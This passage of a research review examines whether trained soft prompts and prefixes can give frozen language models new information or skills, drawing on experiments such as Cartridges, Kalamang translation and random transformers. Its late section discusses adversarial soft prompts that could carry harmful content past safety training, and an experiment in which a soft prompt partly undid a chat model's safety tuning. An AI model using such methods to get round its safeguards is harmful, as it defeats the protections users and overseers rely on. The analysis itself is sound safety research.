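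| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, emotions | 45.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, topics | 92.7 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, dates | 71.2 | 38.8 | 67.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions | 37.3 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, topics | 96.9 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, dates | 76.6 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 52.0 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by 8.1 points on average and the ordinary prefix by 29.4. On LLaMA2, the ordinary prefix did little better than chance on the emotion and date tasks, where random guessing would score 3.6% and 16.7%, respectively.

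Each training set had only one example per class, so the models learned the date task from six examples. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different samples and averaged the results. Training ran for 4,000 steps with two examples per step, so each date question appeared more than 1,300 times. This setup tests how well a method generalises from very few examples rather than what it can express.

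Greater expressivity did not reliably improve scores. With LLaMA2, full fine-tuning scored 28.6 points below LoRA on dates, even though it can produce any weights that LoRA can. Making the new module more expressive by using a small trainable network for $\phi$ lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons.

The learning rate may have put the prefixes at a particular disadvantage. Wang and colleagues report a constant rate of 0.00002. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for soft prompts, 15,000 times higher, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the optimisers and the trained vectors differ. Wang and colleagues used AdamW, which changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so 4,000 steps can move a parameter by about 0.08. That is a large change for an entry in a big weight matrix, where typical values are a few hundredths, but it may be small for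 an entry in a key or value vector.

A prefix trained directly at this rate might therefore stay close to its starting point. Training it through an MLP, as in the original method that the researchers say they followed, would let it move further. Li and Liang found that prefixes initialised from real words did much better than random ones when data was scarce. A random prefix that hardly moved would draw attention away from the input without helping, and this failure would look like the proposed trade-off.

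Wang and colleagues also ran larger experiments, with up to 50,000 training examples for mathematics. PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA at every data size, for instance by 60.0% to 47.5% on the AMC23 competition problems. But the results tables for these experiments don't include an ordinary prefix, so they don't show whether prefixes still do badly with plenty of data.

### Which explanation fits the poor results

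The fixed attention pattern does not convincingly explain the low prefix scores. A chat model can presumably already recognise an emotion or the topic of an article, and Petrov and colleagues expect prefixes to work well on tasks like these. PrefixMemory-Tuning is stronger evidence than the attention maps. It did well without being able to change relative attention within its own layer, so a prefix shouldn't need that ability to do well, at least on these tasks.

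This doesn't establish that the shared softmax is the cause. PrefixMemory-Tuning also has a freely trained matrix, a different nonlinear function and probably more parameters, and the paper doesn't test these changes separately. In He and colleagues' translation experiment, removing the gate $\lambda_i$ from a prefix lowered the score slightly. Ordinary prefixes also beat LoRA in the cross-lingual tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so they don't always do badly on newer models.

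A cleaner test would make only the first of the three changes, replacing $\lambda_i$ with a constant, and tune the learning rate separately for each method. This would help identify why prefixes score poorly on familiar tasks. It would not show whether a prefix can give a model a new skill, because none of the three classification tasks clearly requires one that the base model lacks.

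## Tests of whether trained input vectors can hold facts or skills the model lacks

A direct test of "elicits but cannot teach" has to use something the frozen model lacks, either information, such as a story written after the model's training ended, or a computation, such as a way of counting repeated digits. Petrov and colleagues did not distinguish the two when they suggested that a prefix "cannot gain new knowledge" and only brings out knowledge already in the model. Later experiments show that trained vectors can add a great deal of information, but it is much less clear whether they can add a computation.

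### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a soft prompt of one vector can store. For each text, they put a separate vector at the start of a frozen model's input and trained it until the model predicted that text as well as possible. They then looked for the longest texts on which the model got more than 99% of the tokens right.

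| Model | Project Gutenberg books | Recent fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models' pretraining data may have included the books, but it could not have included the fan fiction, which was posted after October 2024. Words drawn at random from a list of 100,000 follow no pattern that a model could have learned, so their order must have come from the vector rather than the weights.

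The model's familiarity with the text made little difference to how much information the vector held. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for the fan fiction and 4,500 for the random words, by the paper's count. The model can reproduce longer passages of real prose only because it can predict part of the prose without the vector. More vectors hold more text, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

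Petrov and colleagues had to design a transformer in which one vector could produce any sequence. These results show that ordinary pretrained models have much of the same ability. This ability doesn't require attention, since a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention layers, stored 512 tokens in one vector.

Reciting a fixed text is a limited achievement, however, because the vector has to produce only one output and never has to respond to a question. Kuratov and colleagues also supplied the correct earlier tokens when they scored each prediction, so a mistake could not affect later predictions. Their main experiments did not include a weight-tuned model for comparison.

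### Prefixes that stand in for documents

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) trained prefixes that let a model answer questions about a document of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens without having the document in context. Each prefix consisted of trained keys and values in every layer at up to 8,192 positions, far more than in the earlier experiments.

Their simplest method trained the prefix to predict the document's text. The prefix used 107 times less memory than the document's keys and values would need. It memorised the document almost perfectly, but the model then did badly on other kinds of question.

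A better method starts by having the model write questions and answers about chunks of the document, each between 512 and 4,096 tokens long. Training then adjusts the prefix $Z$ so that the model's predictions match those it makes with the chunk in view:

$$\min_Z\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(F(\cdot\mid c,\,x_{<i})\,\Big\|\,F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $c$ is the chunk, $x$ is a conversation about it, $F$ is the frozen model and $F_Z$ is the same model with the prefix. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of next-token probabilities agree. Across the benchmarks, the model answered about as well with these prefixes as it did with the document in context, and it used 38.6 times less memory on average.

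Taken literally, the claim that a prefix adds no knowledge is false, because every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix. If a model can pick up a fact from a document pasted before a question, some prefix can supply that fact. Eyuboglu and colleagues show that training can pack such facts into much less space.

The training target limits what the experiment can show about skills, because the prefix is trained to match the answers the frozen model gives with the text in its context. Matching them requires no computation that the frozen model can't already perform on such a text. The prefix adds information, which the model reads using an ability it gained in pretraining.

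Eyuboglu and colleagues trained prefixes and LoRA adapters on the same synthetic conversations, matched them for memory, and found that the prefixes did better. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about long medical records, the best prefix scored 55.6% and the best LoRA 47.3%. The prefix did best at 0.96 gigabytes, while LoRA got worse at larger sizes and scored 41.3% at that size.

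LoRA also damaged unrelated abilities more than prefix tuning did. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the largest LoRA scored 45.3% and a prefix of similar size scored 54.3%. The paper gives LoRA's starting score as 54.7% in one place and 60.0% in another, so the size of its drop is uncertain. That LoRA had a high rank, 1,632, and the researchers do not settle why it did so much worse. Changing the weights had no visible advantage for storing a document's contents in these tests, though none of them included full fine-tuning.

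### Translating a language the model has never seen

Petrov and colleagues made one testable prediction, that in-context learning will likely fail at translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many translation pairs in the prompt.

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) provides a suitable test using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The researchers gave language models material from a grammar book, a word list and example sentences. They scored translations with chrF, which counts matching runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 45.8 translating into Kalamang and 44.7 translating from it. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6, respectively.

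Those scores are well below the human's, but they don't look like failure. They need some caution because chrF gives credit for partly correct words. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) adds that its researchers could not judge the quality of output in Kalamang because none of them speaks it. In one of the paper's examples of translation into English, glossed sentence pairs from the book helped with grammar more than the book's explanations did. In another, a model given only the sentence pairs got most of "coconut leaves" right but missed "father's family" and "one hundred".

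Eyuboglu and colleagues applied the test to trained prefixes, but only for translation into English. They trained a prefix for Llama-8B on the full 484,000-token grammar book, which is almost four times the length of the model's context window. The prefix beat a prompt containing the first 130,000 tokens of the book by 11.0 chrF points, and matched a prompt containing a 60,000-token version that Tanzer and colleagues had edited for relevance. On the same material, a prefix of about 0.6 gigabytes beat LoRA by 4.5 points.

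The prediction therefore looks wrong as stated. Petrov and colleagues expected failure because they took translation to be a non-algorithmic task, but the distinction between algorithmic and non-algorithmic tasks did not predict what the models could do. A defender of "elicits but cannot teach" could reply that the models could already translate between other languages and look things up in a text, so the Kalamang materials may have given them only words and rules to apply. That is reasonable, but the same could be said of almost any language.

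### Retraining the embeddings of a random network

Even a transformer with random internal layers can learn new computations when its embeddings and output layer are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, including those for positions, and the output layer that turns final vectors into token scores. At a width of 1,024, these models solved all four algorithmic tasks in the study.

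| Task | All weights trained | Embeddings and output layer | Embeddings only | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value that follows a marker | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The scores are medians over ten runs on test inputs. Training only the embeddings was enough for every task except modular addition. On that task, the model correctly answered 68.3% of the training sums but almost none of the others, so it had memorized answers without learning the rule.

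Embedding training differs from soft prompting, so this result doesn't prove that soft prompts can teach algorithms. Embedding training replaces the vectors for content tokens, whereas a soft prompt adds new positions and leaves those vectors unchanged. The one-layer theorem doesn't apply to embedding training because it requires the content vectors to stay the same, and new embeddings can change the match between any query and any key.

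Suppose we take the ascending sorter from Petrov and colleagues' digit-sorting experiment and swap its embeddings, so that 0 gets the vector of 7, 1 gets the vector of 6, and so on. We make the same swap in the output layer and keep every attention matrix frozen. Given 2, 6, 0, the frozen layers now receive the vectors for 5, 1, 7 and sort them as 1, 5, 7, which the output layer turns into 6, 2, 0. The model now sorts in descending order as accurately as it used to sort in ascending order. In the original experiment, a one-vector prefix scored 0% on descending sorting.

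Zhong and Andreas interpret their results as evidence that random transformers already implement the algorithms, up to a choice of how to encode inputs and outputs. However, that encoding can contribute much of the solution. For modular addition, training arranged the numbers in circles, which suits the task because the numbers wrap around at 199. Some of the skill was therefore in the trained embeddings.

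Random layers also have limits. On a task of memorising arbitrary pairs, a fully trained transformer of width 128 got 80.5% right, while a random one with trained embeddings got 4.5%. When Zhong and Andreas trained a random transformer of width 512 to imitate other small transformers, its errors rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32. They conclude that training embeddings works best when a computation needs only a few dimensions of the model's internal vectors.

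*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* tested actual soft prompts on an untrained transformer, but on a much easier coin-flip task. The prompts' success depended on averaging, which softmax attention does even without training. Nobody has shown that a soft prompt can make a random transformer add ten-digit numbers with the ordinary embeddings left in place.

### Whether a failed prefix shows that a skill is missing

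Petrov and colleagues propose treating a failed prefix as a sign that the model lacks a skill. This test works only if training finds a good prefix whenever one exists, and it often doesn't. On LongHealth, Eyuboglu and colleagues reached 29.9% when they started training from random vectors and 55.3% when they started from the keys and values of the document's opening tokens. Both runs used the same model and the same set of possible prefixes. A researcher who tried only the random start might have concluded that the model could not use the medical records.

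Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turned the idea into a measurement. If $L(n)$ is the loss that a soft prompt of $n$ vectors reaches on a task, the distance from the model to a target loss $T$ is

$$C=\min\{\,n : L(n)\le T\,\}.$$

The more vectors it takes to bring out a skill, from one to hundreds, the further that skill is from the model's normal behaviour. When there is no obvious target loss, Nordby looks for the number of vectors beyond which adding more stops helping. The proposal is meant for safety evaluations, in which researchers want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

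With small models from the Pythia family, the distances varied widely. Four vectors were enough to make a 70-million-parameter model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. On records of chess games, the same model's loss kept falling until the prompt reached about 512 vectors, but even the best prompted model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models have little latent chess ability and that the long prompts mostly improved surface features such as move format, though the models may have abilities that depend on a different notation.

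The length of a soft prompt is an imperfect measure of how hard a behaviour is to reach, because the prompt also carries information. Nordby's models needed more vectors to repeat a nine-token string than to repeat a single token, but the longer prompt also had to specify more tokens, so its length doesn't show that repetition itself was harder to reach. Kuratov and colleagues fitted hundreds of random words into one vector, so even a behaviour that one vector produces may have come mostly from the vector rather than the model.

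Training problems affect these measurements too. On a path-finding task, the 410-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.544 with 16 vectors but 0.588 with 64, although a longer prompt should usually be able to do at least as well as a shorter one. Nordby notes that most runs stopped before they had converged. The paper warns that stopping early can be misleading and that it isn't always clear how much further a prompt could improve.

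Nordby also disagrees with Petrov and colleagues about prefixes. He leaves LoRA and prefix tuning out of his measurements because both act on a model's internal layers and might add capabilities the original model lacked. Petrov and colleagues' diagnostic works only if prefixes cannot add such capabilities.

### Whether a prompt can create a harmful behaviour

Petrov and colleagues also infer that current safety training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them. They reason that if prompts and prefixes cannot give a model new harmful behaviours, an adversarial prompt that gets a safety-trained model to misbehave must be using skills the model already had.

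Counting bits gives better evidence than the attention theorem that short text prompts draw out content already stored in the model's weights. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most about 300 bits, so if such a prompt produces a page of accurate, specialised instructions, most of the content must come from the weights. The argument weakens as the prompt gets longer, and it fails for soft prompts because a single vector can hold a page of text. An attacker who can insert trained vectors could therefore supply the harmful content along with the instruction to produce it.

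A new harmful behaviour can also come from skills the model already has. A model that writes polite emails and follows conditional instructions has the skills to send a fraudulent request whenever a certain name appears. Petrov and colleagues' prefixes made a model combine sorting with adding one, which it had never done together. To rule out new harmful behaviours, they would have to show that no combination of existing skills is harmful, and their experiments do not address that.

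Safety tests that use only text prompts may therefore reveal little about soft prompts. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space away from natural language, so comparing the two directly may be misleading. They also argue that soft prompts could be a vulnerability, because nobody can currently read them. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a research note that proposes a way to read them, illustrates the problem with a soft prompt trained to produce concise answers. The vocabulary entries nearest to that prompt's vectors include "London" and a Chinese word meaning "to intimidate".

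One of Nordby's experiments fits the idea that training masks behaviours. He took a chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and trained soft prompts to make it predict web text as the original model did. With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss fell from 2.334 to 2.294, close to the 2.285 that the original model reached with a prompt of the same length. In sample conversations, the prompted chat model engaged far more readily in questionable behaviour. Nordby had not trained the prompt to cause harm, so it probably undid part of the chat training. The experiment covers only one small model and does not show that every harmful behaviour a soft prompt can produce was already in the model.

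### What a fair test needs

Testing whether trained input vectors can teach a model new information or a new skill requires evidence that the model lacked it before tuning. This is straightforward for information, since researchers can use random words or text written after pretraining. A low score before tuning is not enough to show that a model lacks a skill. The four-task model scored about 25% on each of its tasks before tuning, although it had already learned all of them.

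Controlling the pretraining data would give better evidence. Researchers could train a language model on a corpus with every example of some computation removed, then check that text prompts with worked examples fail to bring it out. They should also try the same soft prompt or prefix on an untrained copy of the model to see how much the architecture contributes by itself. The tuned model would then have to succeed on inputs that were not in the tuning data. Otherwise, researchers could mistake stored answers for a learned rule, as the modular-addition scores show.

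The test also needs a control model that is fully fine-tuned on the same data. If the control fails too, the data or the training procedure may be at fault, and the prefix's failure is uninformative. If the control succeeds, researchers still have to try several prefix lengths, starting points and learning rates before they attribute the failure to a limit of the prefix itself.

Among tests of new information, the document experiments come closest to meeting both requirements. The Kalamang prefix supplied material that was almost certainly absent from pretraining, and LoRA trained on the same conversations did worse. Among tests of new computations, the double-histogram experiment has a weight-tuned control, but it used one small model that may already have been able to count. Nobody has run a test that meets both requirements for a new computation in a model pretrained on ordinary text.
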